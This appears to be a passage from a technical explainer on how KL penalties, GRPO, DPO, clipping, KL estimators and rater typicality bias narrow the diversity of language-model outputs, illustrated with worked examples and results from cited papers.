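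The argument is mathematically sound and refutes the claim that reverse KL forces a model to concentrate on one answer. It is less informative about real language models, because steps 2 and 4 assume that the model can represent the target and that training reaches it.

### Reversing the penalty

With a forward-KL penalty the objective is

average reward − β × KL(reference model ‖ trained model)

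At the optimum, an extra sliver of probability must again be worth the same on every response. Its worth is now r(y) + β p_ref(y)/p(y), and setting that equal to a constant Λ gives

p(y) = β p_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward is no longer in an exponent, so the odds grow much more slowly as β shrinks. For raters who prefer coffee to tea 60–40 and an indifferent reference model, the two penalties leave tea with these shares:

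| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| 0.01 | below 10^−15 % | 1.2% |

The direction of the penalty therefore makes a large difference at a given β. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that mode coverage depends mainly on other things, such as the strength of the penalty. The example of the two drinks partly supports this, because a reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.19 would also leave tea with about 11%.

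The two penalties differ more clearly on bad answers. If a response's reward is 5 points below the best, the forward-KL penalty at β = 0.1 leaves it with about 2% of its original probability. The reverse-KL penalty at β = 0.19 cuts its odds against the best response by a factor of more than 100 billion. The forward-KL penalty preserves minority answers partly because it keeps some probability on every answer, including nonsense. Neither penalty corrects imbalances inherited from the reference model, since two responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio under both.

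A forward-KL penalty also does not turn training into a forward-KL fit. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If the objective were a forward KL to some fixed target h, then h(y) would have to combine p_ref(y) with a reward-dependent multiple of the model's own probability p(y). But then h would change whenever the model did, so it could not be fixed, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. Training with this penalty therefore doesn't automatically produce the "mass-covering" behaviour of the wide bell curve.

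A real forward-KL fit would be SFT on samples from the target distribution, but drawing those samples requires Z, so they are normally unavailable. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that methods which sample many responses and fine-tune on the high-scoring ones can be understood as an approximation of this. They also note that GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, may have been estimating the forward KL by accident, so a paper's label for its penalty isn't always accurate.

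### Changing the rewards instead

If the target is the problem, the natural remedy is a different target, which is the aim of MARA, the reward adjustment that GX-Chen and colleagues propose. A response counts as good if its reward passes a chosen threshold, and the anchor z is the good response in each batch that the reference model finds most probable. MARA replaces the reward of every good response y with

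r(z) + β log[p_ref(z)/p_ref(y)]

and leaves the other rewards alone, so p_ref(y) cancels in the target formula and every good response gets the same probability.

Which preferences the target keeps depends on the threshold. If coffee and tea both pass, the target no longer reflects the raters' 60–40 split or any other. The target also gives the same probability to each exact text that passes, which brings back the counting problem that Xiao and colleagues ran into. If each token has a probability of one half and β = 0.1, a 60-token answer gets about 2.1 more points of reward than an equally good 30-token answer. There are also far more long texts than short ones, so the target, taken literally, would favour long-winded versions of an answer as long as they still passed the threshold.

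GX-Chen and colleagues tried MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, they asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2. A program gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary rewards ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often. MARA also matched ordinary training on correctness while producing more variety, with either reverse or forward KL as the penalty.

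This result supports MARA better than it supports the theory that the target alone causes the narrowing. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the exact target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s at every β. Runs that end on only 1s and runs that end on only 2s cannot both have reached that target. Training went past the target and lost variety that the objective would have kept.

The second task used learned preferences. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a reward model, then drew ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts and counted how many were distinct:

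| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Embedding diversity | Reward from a second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The standard errors on the distinct counts are about 0.25, so the difference between MARA with reverse KL and ordinary training is within the noise. The forward-KL version is about two standard errors above RLOO. Embedding diversity fell in every trained model, and MARA did not restore it. Ordinary training had hardly reduced the distinct count, so there was little loss for MARA to reverse.

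The third task used MARA to train a model that designs drug molecules, with a computed score as the reward. At the lower of two score thresholds, MARA found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method in each of two settings. A measure of how many structurally different groups those molecules formed was 59 with MARA and 67 with the standard method in one setting, and 36 and 35 in the other. MARA therefore found high-scoring molecules more efficiently, but there was no sign that it covered a wider range of them.

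### When training falls short of the target

The argument that direction matters starts from the two assumptions about representing and reaching the target. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so it cannot set each probability independently as a table can. If it cannot represent the target, the bell-curve problem applies. This happened to the toy models in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, which became accurate but narrow under reward training. It is unknown how far the same limitation affects a model with billions of weights.

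Reverse KL is convenient because it needs samples only from the model being trained, but each update then depends on what the model happens to write. If a good answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1% of batches of eight responses will contain it, and in the other batches its high reward has no direct effect on the update. A forward-KL fit would sample from the target, where the good answer is common, and would raise its probability from the start. If the model is flexible enough, both methods eventually reach the same distribution, but they could produce very different models if training stops after a few hundred steps.

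Li, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that reverse KL reinforces the first successful solution a model finds. Their derivation doesn't quite establish this. They treat ordinary reward training as minimising reverse KL to a target proportional to exp(r/α), and let α go to zero because there is no entropy bonus. In that limit, if one solution has the highest reward, the target puts all its probability on that solution. A forward-KL fit to this target would be just as narrow. The collapse in their derivation therefore comes from the target, as it does in the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues. Their claim about the first solution found needs evidence from training runs.

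### Experiments that change the divergence

The evidence from preference optimisation comes from Wang and colleagues, who extended DPO to a family of divergences in 2023. The implied reward of a response becomes β f′(p/p_ref) plus a constant, where f defines the divergence. For reverse KL, f′ is a logarithm, which gives ordinary DPO. For forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u, which gives the same optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues later derived for a forward-KL penalty. Wang and colleagues report that changing the divergence trades reward against diversity.

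That isn't evidence that reverse KL makes the fit mode-seeking. DPO trains on fixed pairs, and its loss measures how well the model predicts the labels. The choice of divergence affects only the formula that converts probabilities into rewards, so it changes the target. In the coffee example at β = 0.1, a perfect fit to the same 60–40 labels gives tea a probability of 1.7% with reverse KL and 10.8% with forward KL.

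*The Choice of Divergence* reports larger effects, using checkable answers instead of preferences. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL. They tested it on Bird (SQL problems that match the training data), Spider (a different set of SQL problems) and maths problems, which the training did not cover. Each score is the percentage of problems for which at least one attempt was correct, with 16 attempts per problem for SQL and between 8 and 64 for maths.

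| Model | Bird | Spider | Maths average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward-KL version | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

On Bird, the direction of the KL penalty made almost no difference, and reverse KL preserved more than no penalty did. On problems unlike the training data, the forward-KL model did much better than the reverse-KL model, whose maths score fell below even that of the model trained without a penalty.

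But the forward-KL version changes more than the direction of the divergence. Before training, the researchers drew eight answers to each of 8,958 prompts and set aside the 2,248 prompts that the model got right at least six times. On those prompts, they dropped the reward and trained the model to reproduce its own earlier correct answers. On the rest, they used the reward with no penalty. The forward-KL term is therefore SFT on stored correct answers, which the paper describes as rehearsal. Rehearsal could preserve old skills regardless of the divergence used. In a variant based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure, rehearsing on every prompt raised the Bird score to 76.6, above the original model's, although the accuracy of the model's single best guess fell below GRPO's.

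Their runs with α-divergences, which lie between the two kinds of KL, give a fairer comparison. As α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, moving towards forward KL, the Spider score rose from 80.1 to 83.6 and the Bird score from 69.1 to 70.4. This suggests that the choice of divergence matters, though the reverse-KL baseline beat all three α settings on Bird. The scores also measure only which problems a model can still solve. They cannot show whether its phrasing has become less varied, because a model that solved every problem the same way each time would still score 100%.

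*Beyond Mode Collapse* also uses checkable answers, mainly for hard combinatorial problems such as finding short routes. Its method, DMPO, samples a group of responses and gives each a target share proportional to exp(r/α). This target does not use a reference model. DMPO then computes the model's shares from the average log probability per token and adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss. Average solution quality, relative to a near-optimal solver, rose from 40.1% to 43.9% on text problems and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems with images.

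These are real gains in solution quality, but they don't show what forward KL does. *Beyond Mode Collapse* justifies the squared error as an approximation to forward KL when the two distributions are close, but reverse KL has the same approximation then. The per-token average also hides large imbalances. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.05 in average log probability, their shares in DMPO's formula are nearly equal, yet the model is about 150 times as likely to write one as the other. And since the group comes from the current model, an answer the model has stopped writing gets no share. DMPO may well help by spreading credit over several good solutions, but that is different from covering every peak of a target distribution.

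### Different meanings and a remaining question of fact

Much of the disagreement is about what "mode collapse" means. Juneja and colleagues say that a KL penalty prevents it, and GX-Chen and colleagues say that KL-penalised training is designed to produce it, although both start from the same target formula. Juneja and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that almost every response has become impossible. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as multimodal only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. A 98 to 2 split between two good answers is therefore collapsed under the second definition but not the first. A model can also count as collapsed under the second definition when training has changed nothing, if the reference model was already that lopsided.

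The term "mode-seeking" has a similar problem. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025), which replaces the reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL one in maths training, argues that mode-seeking confines models to answers the base model already gives. Those models stay too close to the reference model, whereas Wang and colleagues object that models lose the variety the reference model had. A weaker reverse-KL penalty would ease the first problem but, when rewards differ, generally make the second worse.

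It is also unclear how much the direction of the fit matters when training stops short of the target. None of these language-model experiments settles this, because each one that changed the divergence also changed the target, the data or the loss. The task with 1s and 2s would allow a test that keeps the target the same. Since both numbers receive the same reward and everything else receives nothing, the target at a small β is almost exactly the base model's output distribution with the invalid answers removed. Sampling from it is easy, so one could fine-tune a copy of the model on those samples, which is a forward-KL fit, and train another copy by reinforcement learning with the usual penalty. If only the second copy ended up producing a single number, the fitting method would be responsible, but the test would still have to separate the effect of the divergence's direction from the effects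 of learning from one's own samples.

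## How the training process narrows outputs further

A model that learns from its own samples can lose variety that its target distribution would keep. This happened in the runs that ended up producing only 1s or only 2s, even though both numbers earned the same reward. Several ordinary features of training contribute to this loss. Researchers have measured the effects of some of them in preference training, and have shown others only in reasoning tasks or in theory.

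### Common responses get more updates

PPO and GRPO learn only from responses that the model writes. Each update raises or lowers a response's probability according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. If two responses are equally good but the model writes one more often, the updates raise that one's probability more often.

Suppose a model gives response A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%, and that A and B each earn a reward of 1 while C earns 0. If the model wrote only A and B, both advantages would be zero and nothing would change on average. With C included, the average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5, but a batch of ten contains on average three As and two Bs.

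To follow this over time, give each response a logit z, a raw score that the model converts into a probability by taking exp(z) and dividing by the total. The slope of the average reward with respect to a response's logit is the response's probability p times its advantage a. Plain gradient ascent moves each logit at that rate, and log(p_A/p_B) is just z_A − z_B, so

rate of change of log(p_A/p_B) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B

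This is the central result of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In the example both advantages equal the probability of C, so the rate is p_C × (p_A − p_B). A therefore pulls away from B for as long as the model still gives bad answers. Solving the equations gives these splits:

| Share of bad answers | A–B split among good answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60–40 |
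| 10% | 69–31 |
| 1% | 83–17 |
| 0.1% | 93–7 |

B's share tends towards zero, but more and more slowly. After the 10% row, each row takes about eight times as much training to reach as the one before it.

The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable under this objective, even with a KL penalty, is too strong. Once A's lead over B exceeds its lead under the reference model, a KL penalty lowers A's reward relative to B's, so a long enough run would return to 60–40. But the correction is weak, at about 0.06 points of reward when the split is 83–17 and β = 0.05.

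The result also depends on the optimiser. The paper's abstract gives a different rule, in which the log ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward. That rule describes the natural gradient, a variant of gradient ascent that removes the multiplication by p. Under it, equal rewards would leave the 60–40 split unchanged. Neither rule is exact for a real model, because developers train language models with optimisers other than these two and the same weights affect every response.

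Multiplying by p can outweigh a difference in quality for a while. Suppose a common answer has a probability of 50% and a reward of 0.8, a rare one has a probability of 5% and a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The common answer's logit then rises about six times as fast as the rare one's. Once the bad answers are gone, the common answer's advantage is close to zero and the rare answer's is about 0.2. Exact training would therefore eventually favour the rare answer, but a real run may have stopped sampling it by then.

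Chance also narrows outputs. A reward model gives slightly different scores to equally good responses, and small batches over-represent some of them. These errors cancel on average, but in a single run they can push the model towards one of two equally good responses. The updates shrink as the model stops writing the other response, so the run tends to stay there. This could explain why some runs ended on 1s and others on 2s.

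The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. The logit of outcome i then changes at the rate r_i − p_i × (the sum of all rewards), which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. A and B would end at 50–50 from any starting point. The algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates the probabilities from the sampled group. If 12 of 16 samples are A and 4 are B, it multiplies each A's reward by 1.33 and each B's by 4, so both outcomes have the same total weight.

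One experiment used a small grid world with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Ordinary GRPO found both early on but later ended up at the one with 35 paths almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO kept reaching both, although it still used only a few paths to each.

They also fine-tuned language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid solutions, and counted how many of the solutions each model produced. All these runs included a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

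| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 61% |

The gain depends on the settings. On causal graphs, groups of 4 samples recovered only 17.6%. At one setting, groups of 16 gave 44%, groups of 32 gave 26% and groups of 64 gave 42%.

The remedy is hard to use with preferences for two reasons. First, it requires outcomes to recur within a group, and two stories hardly ever have identical text. If all 16 samples differ, the method multiplies every reward by 16 and corrects nothing, so a developer would first have to group stories by some feature, such as the heroine's name. Second, the final split depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Rewards of 1 and 2 give a 33–67 split, while rewards of 11 and 12 give 48–52, even though both pairs describe the same preference under the Bradley-Terry model.

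These experiments all used rewards computed by a program. RLHF also learns from the model's own samples, so unequal sampling should affect it too, but the experiments did not test that. DPO on a fixed set of pairs avoids this particular problem because it uses each pair equally often, even if the model would rarely write either response.

### Where the probability of a rejected response goes

DPO has a different weakness. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. If the preferred response drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". The lost probability must go to responses outside the pair.

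Suppose a model answers a question with one of four tokens: Yes (70%), No (20%), Maybe (9%) or Never (1%). The preference label marks No as better than Never. Taken alone, the downward push on Never makes gradient descent lower Never's logit and raise every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The second row below shows the effect of a step of size 1, and the third row shows the same push applied to Yes instead.

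| | Yes | No | Maybe | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| After pushing Never down | 80.3% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| After pushing Yes down | 59.5% | 28.0% | 11.3% | 1.2% |

Yes gained ten percentage points, nearly all from No and Maybe, because Never had only one to lose. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the "squeezing effect". It proves that pushing down a rejected token always lowers that token's probability and always raises that of the most probable other token. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability when the distribution is already peaked and the rejected token is already improbable. Pushing down a common token, as in the third row, spreads probability out instead. Preference pairs written by people or other models often contain text that the model itself would hardly ever write, so squeezing should be worse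 with them than with pairs sampled from the model.

But DPO also pushes No up. When both pushes act at the same position in the text, they raise No's logit and lower Never's by equal amounts, leaving the logits of Yes and Maybe unchanged. No then rises to 41% and Yes falls to 52%. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation. Their account applies after the two responses diverge, when each word of the rejected response follows different text from its counterpart in the preferred one, so no matching upward push offsets the downward push.

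Razin and colleagues show that the preferred response can lose probability even when both responses are single tokens. A model computes each token's logit by multiplying the token's vector with a vector for the preceding text. If "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. The subtraction cancels what the two vectors have in common. Any other token whose vector points in the resulting direction gains probability.

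A toy version with two-number vectors shows how this can go wrong. The token vectors are (−2, 1) for No, (−3, 0) for Never, (2, 1) for Yes and (0, 0) for Maybe, where the first number roughly represents agreement. No minus Never is (1, 1), so adding half of that difference to the text's vector changes the logits by −0.5 for No, −1.5 for Never and +1.5 for Yes. The odds of No over Never improve from 20 to 1 to 54 to 1, as intended, but the probability of No falls from 20% to 3.6% and that of Yes rises to 94%. The toy version keeps the token vectors fixed, whereas real training also adjusts them.

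Razin and colleagues observed this in three real models. After a short round of SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model on one prompt at a time, with preferred and rejected answers that were each a single token. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 21 percentage points in every setting they report. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the probability went to other spellings such as "yes".

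The same failure can occur with full-length responses. Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two chat models responding to unsafe requests, and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the preferred and rejected answers were very similar. Training on these pairs with DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

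They also developed a score for how similar the vectors that the model computes for the two responses in a pair are. On subsets of a general preference dataset, ranking by this score exactly matched ranking by the size of the fall, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other was not a useful predictor. Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals.

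Likelihood displacement is therefore well established in preference training, at least for small models. It doesn't necessarily narrow the output, because the lost probability could spread over many responses. Razin and colleagues did not measure variety, and they note that DPO's general success suggests the displacement is often harmless.

Any training that changes the model's distribution lowers the average log probability of responses sampled from the reference model, because the average of log(p/p_ref) over those responses equals −KL(reference‖trained), which is negative whenever the two distributions differ. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that some researchers use this identity to argue that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. That follows only if the preferred responses resemble random samples from the reference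 model. They might not, because raters chose them, although SFT on those same responses brings the model closer to them.

### Evidence that DPO sharpens the model

Better evidence for narrowing comes from which responses gained probability. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 pairs, using models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and tracked the log probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. These included the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and scrambled text. All of these became less likely during DPO, so other responses must have gained probability.

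They then fed the model each preferred response token by token and added up the log probabilities of the model's top-ranked token at each position, which was not necessarily the token in the response. That total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. For a 100-token response, the typical top token's probability would have risen from 32% to 53%. The model's output distribution therefore sharpened during actual preference training, reinforcing the tokens to which the model already gave the highest probability.

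Two further results support squeezing as the cause. The other responses lost probability faster when the model had more SFT beforehand, which makes the starting distribution more peaked. When Ren and Sutherland added the rejected responses to the SFT data, so that DPO was no longer pushing down improbable text, the top tokens gained probability more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time.

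*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes the problem to rejected responses that are too easy. DPO gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly, but the reduction is often too small to stop it pushing down responses that are already very unlikely. On this view, the problem is how DPO regulates that push, not preference optimisation itself. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of low-scoring samples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, with a score that flags harmful tokens before each update.

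Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing might make a model keep repeating phrases, because a more peaked distribution makes repeated phrases easier to sample. They did not count phrases in their models' outputs, and the report of repetition they cite, by Holtzman and colleagues, is from 2020, three years before DPO. That report describes text that degenerates into repetition, which is closer to looping than to the same phrase appearing in answers to unrelated prompts.

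DPO can also reduce looping when the preference pairs penalise it. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes about 7,000 examples, each pairing a response that contains loops or long repeated passages with a response to the same request that has neither. After DPO on these pairs, both the 7-billion and 29-billion-parameter models repeated themselves significantly less on requests that tended to trigger the problem. The effect of the preferences outweighed any squeezing that took place.

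### Clipped updates and random rewards

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from the same batch, so they use clipping to limit how far each token's probability can move. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, the algorithm ignores further pushes in the same direction from that batch.

The upper limit is proportional to a token's starting probability. A token that starts at 1% reaches its limit at 1.2%, a token at 80% can climb to 96%, and a token above 83% can never reach its limit. If the rewards are random, upward and downward pushes are equally likely. But once a rare token rises past its limit, only the downward pushes still count, and they bring its probability back down. This never happens to a very common token. The lower limit protects both kinds of token from falling further, so on balance clipping favours tokens that are already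 common, even when the rewards are random.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, proposed this bias to explain why training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The model often wrote its solutions in the style of Python code without running any, and the share of such solutions rose from 65% to over 90% when it was trained with uninformative or misleading rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from such rewards. *Spurious Rewards* suggests that the Qwen model's code-style solutions were more often correct, so amplifying the style raised the score without teaching the model any mathematics.

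Later work disputes both the cause and the size of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results, and argued that the papers had underestimated the original models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the clipping bias carries any useful learning signal.

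*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and describes two explanations besides clipping. The first is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second is that gains depend on the model's strength, since random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family and the clipping bias looks too small to teach a model anything. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

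The rise in code-style answers is more relevant to narrowing than the accuracy is. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the benchmark, that would explain a higher score, but it wouldn't by itself explain why code-style answers rose from two thirds of solutions to nine tenths. The result suggests that training can amplify a style without rewarding it. Clipping is a plausible cause, though the chance drift described earlier could also contribute.

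All of this evidence comes from experiments on mathematical reasoning that did not use preference labels. RLHF with PPO uses the same kind of clipping, so the bias could operate there too. DPO has no clipping step, so this bias does not apply to it.

### When training length replaces the penalty

Some recipes leave out the KL penalty, as the last stage of Olmo 3's reasoning branch does. The objective then has no term that preserves variety, so how much variety remains depends on when training stops.

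The natural-gradient rule makes the connection with β exact. If the log ratio of two responses grows in proportion to their difference in reward, then after a training time t the model is

p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(t × r(y)) / Z

This is the formula for the target distribution with t in place of 1/β. In the coffee example, a model trained without any penalty passes through the 60–40 split at t = 1 and reaches 98.3% coffee at t = 10. Doubling the length of training has the same effect as halving β in the target formula. Other optimisers follow different paths, but nothing makes them stop at a varied distribution either.

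Under the same rule, a nominal β can be misleading when training stops early. With a penalty, the log ratio moves from its starting value by (reward gap/β) × (1 − exp(−βt)). With β = 0.01, the target ratio of coffee to tea is about 4 × 10^17 to 1, but a run that stops at t = 10 reaches only 47 to 1, which is about what a β of 0.105 would give if training ran to the end.

DPO has a related problem, even though its loss includes β. Datasets often contain only one label for each pair. If one rater chose coffee and nobody else judged the pair, its labels are split 100–0, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows. If the model is flexible enough, no finite gap minimises the loss, whatever the value of β. The length of training limits the gap, as does any influence from other pairs. Ren and Sutherland's top tokens kept gaining probability over several passes through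 the same data, which is consistent with this explanation, though they did not compare different values of β.

A penalty can also be ineffective even when it is in the code. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training software estimates the KL divergence from samples. The simplest estimate, K1, is log(p/p_ref) for each sampled token. Another, K3, is p_ref/p − 1 − log(p_ref/p), which usually varies less between samples. Both equal the true divergence on average. But training needs the slope of the divergence, and the slope it gets depends on whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss.

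When K1 goes into the loss, the penalty disappears on average. The software differentiates log p for the sampled responses, and the average of that slope is

Σ p(y) × [slope of log p(y)] = slope of Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. The KL estimate still appears in the training logs, and the developer can set β to any value, but all it contributes is noise. When K1 goes into the reward, the slope is correct.

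GRPO normally puts K3 into the loss. The slope for each sample is then −(p_ref/p) × [slope of log p]. Averaging over the model's samples multiplies the weight p_ref/p by p, which leaves p_ref, so the average is the slope of the forward KL at each token. A token that has become rare gets a large weight when it is sampled, but it is seldom sampled. If tea's probability has fallen from 40% to 1.7%, a sample of tea has about 24 times the weight it had at the start, but 87% of batches of eight samples contain no tea.

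Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with each combination:

| Estimate | Where it goes | Average slope | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Sometimes unstable, otherwise much like no penalty |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Forward KL per token | Stable |

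Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better accuracy than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model's scores with K1 were on average 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on science questions unlike the training data. In separate runs where the samples came from an outdated copy of the model, both versions prevented the instability that appeared without a penalty.

These tests measured accuracy on reasoning tasks, not variety, so the effect of a faulty penalty on repeated phrasing is still an inference. RLHF with PPO traditionally adds its penalty to the reward, which is the correct place for K1. The risk is greater when developers apply GRPO-style code to a learned reward model, because a reported β of 0.05 could mean the intended penalty, a forward-KL penalty or none at all.

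## When the preferences favour familiar wording

If raters prefer familiar wording, a model can become repetitive just by learning their preferences accurately. Raters might prefer familiar text in general, which would pull the answers to each prompt towards the most typical answer and should mainly increase repetition among answers to the same prompt. Or they might prefer particular words and formats. Training would then reward these wherever they fit, so they should recur more often across different prompts.

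### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "typicality bias" for a tendency to favour the more conventional of two responses when it is no better than the other. The researchers expected to find this bias because of several results in cognitive psychology. People come to like things they have met often (the mere-exposure effect), tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and are less critical of information that fits what they already believe.

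Testing for the bias requires a measure of familiarity and a way to hold quality equal. For familiarity, Zhang and colleagues used the probability that a base model gives to a text, since pretraining makes common kinds of text probable. For quality, they turned to HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. It contains 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They modelled the reward as

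r(y) = q(y) + α log p_ref(y)

where q(y) is the true quality of the response and α is the weight that raters put on typicality. If raters ignore familiarity, α is zero. A Bradley-Terry regression on the matched pairs, predicting which response scored higher for helpfulness, put α at 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and at 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

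The effect on a single comparison is modest. If one response is more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the differences in the data, raters find it more helpful about 59% of the time (odds of between 1.42 and 1.47 to 1). An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for differences in correctness gave slightly lower values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

However, one of two equally correct answers may be clearer or more complete, and a base model probably assigns a low probability to clumsy writing. The regression also has no term for length. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for good writing.

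A second test has the same problem to a greater degree, because it did not control for quality at all. Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and checked how often five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They did so in 54% to 62% of pairs, but better answers may simply be more probable. The rate was higher with larger base models, which could mean that they measure typicality more accurately or that they are better at assigning higher probability to good answers. GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so the result there is not direct evidence about human psychology.

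### How the bias sharpens the target

Putting this reward into the formula for the target distribution gives

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp( [q(y) + α log p_ref(y)] / β )

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponential of (α/β) log p_ref(y) is p_ref(y) to the power α/β, so the two factors of p_ref combine:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their proportions depend only on the reference model's probabilities and the power they are raised to. Without typicality bias the power is 1, and the responses keep the proportions they had under the reference model. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which shifts probability towards the responses the reference model already produced most often.

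Suppose the reference model gives three equally good answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and α/β is 5, so the power is 6. Raising each probability to the sixth power and rescaling gives about 95%, 4.4% and 0.4%, and the effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.2. Sampling whole answers from the reference model at a temperature of one sixth would have the same result. The ranking stays the same, so typicality bias alone cannot make a less common answer the most common one, at least among answers of equal quality.

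MARA, the reward adjustment of GX-Chen and colleagues, gives improbable answers a bonus. In the formula, this amounts to setting α to −β among the good responses, which makes the power zero and all of those responses equally probable.

One simplification here is using the same model as both the reference and the measure of typicality. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, whereas the reference model in preference training is usually an SFT model. If the two differ, the target for equally good answers is p_ref(y) × p_base(y)^(α/β), which still favours conventional text but can rank the answers differently.

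### Why response length matters

This formula uses the log probability of a whole response, but the regression that estimated α used the average log probability per token. For a response of L tokens, the average is the total divided by L, so the power should be 1 + α/(βL) with these estimates.

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power for a one-token answer is 6.7, which sharpens the distribution even more than in the example. For responses of 100 tokens, the power is only 1.06, which would move three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to about 51%, 30% and 19%.

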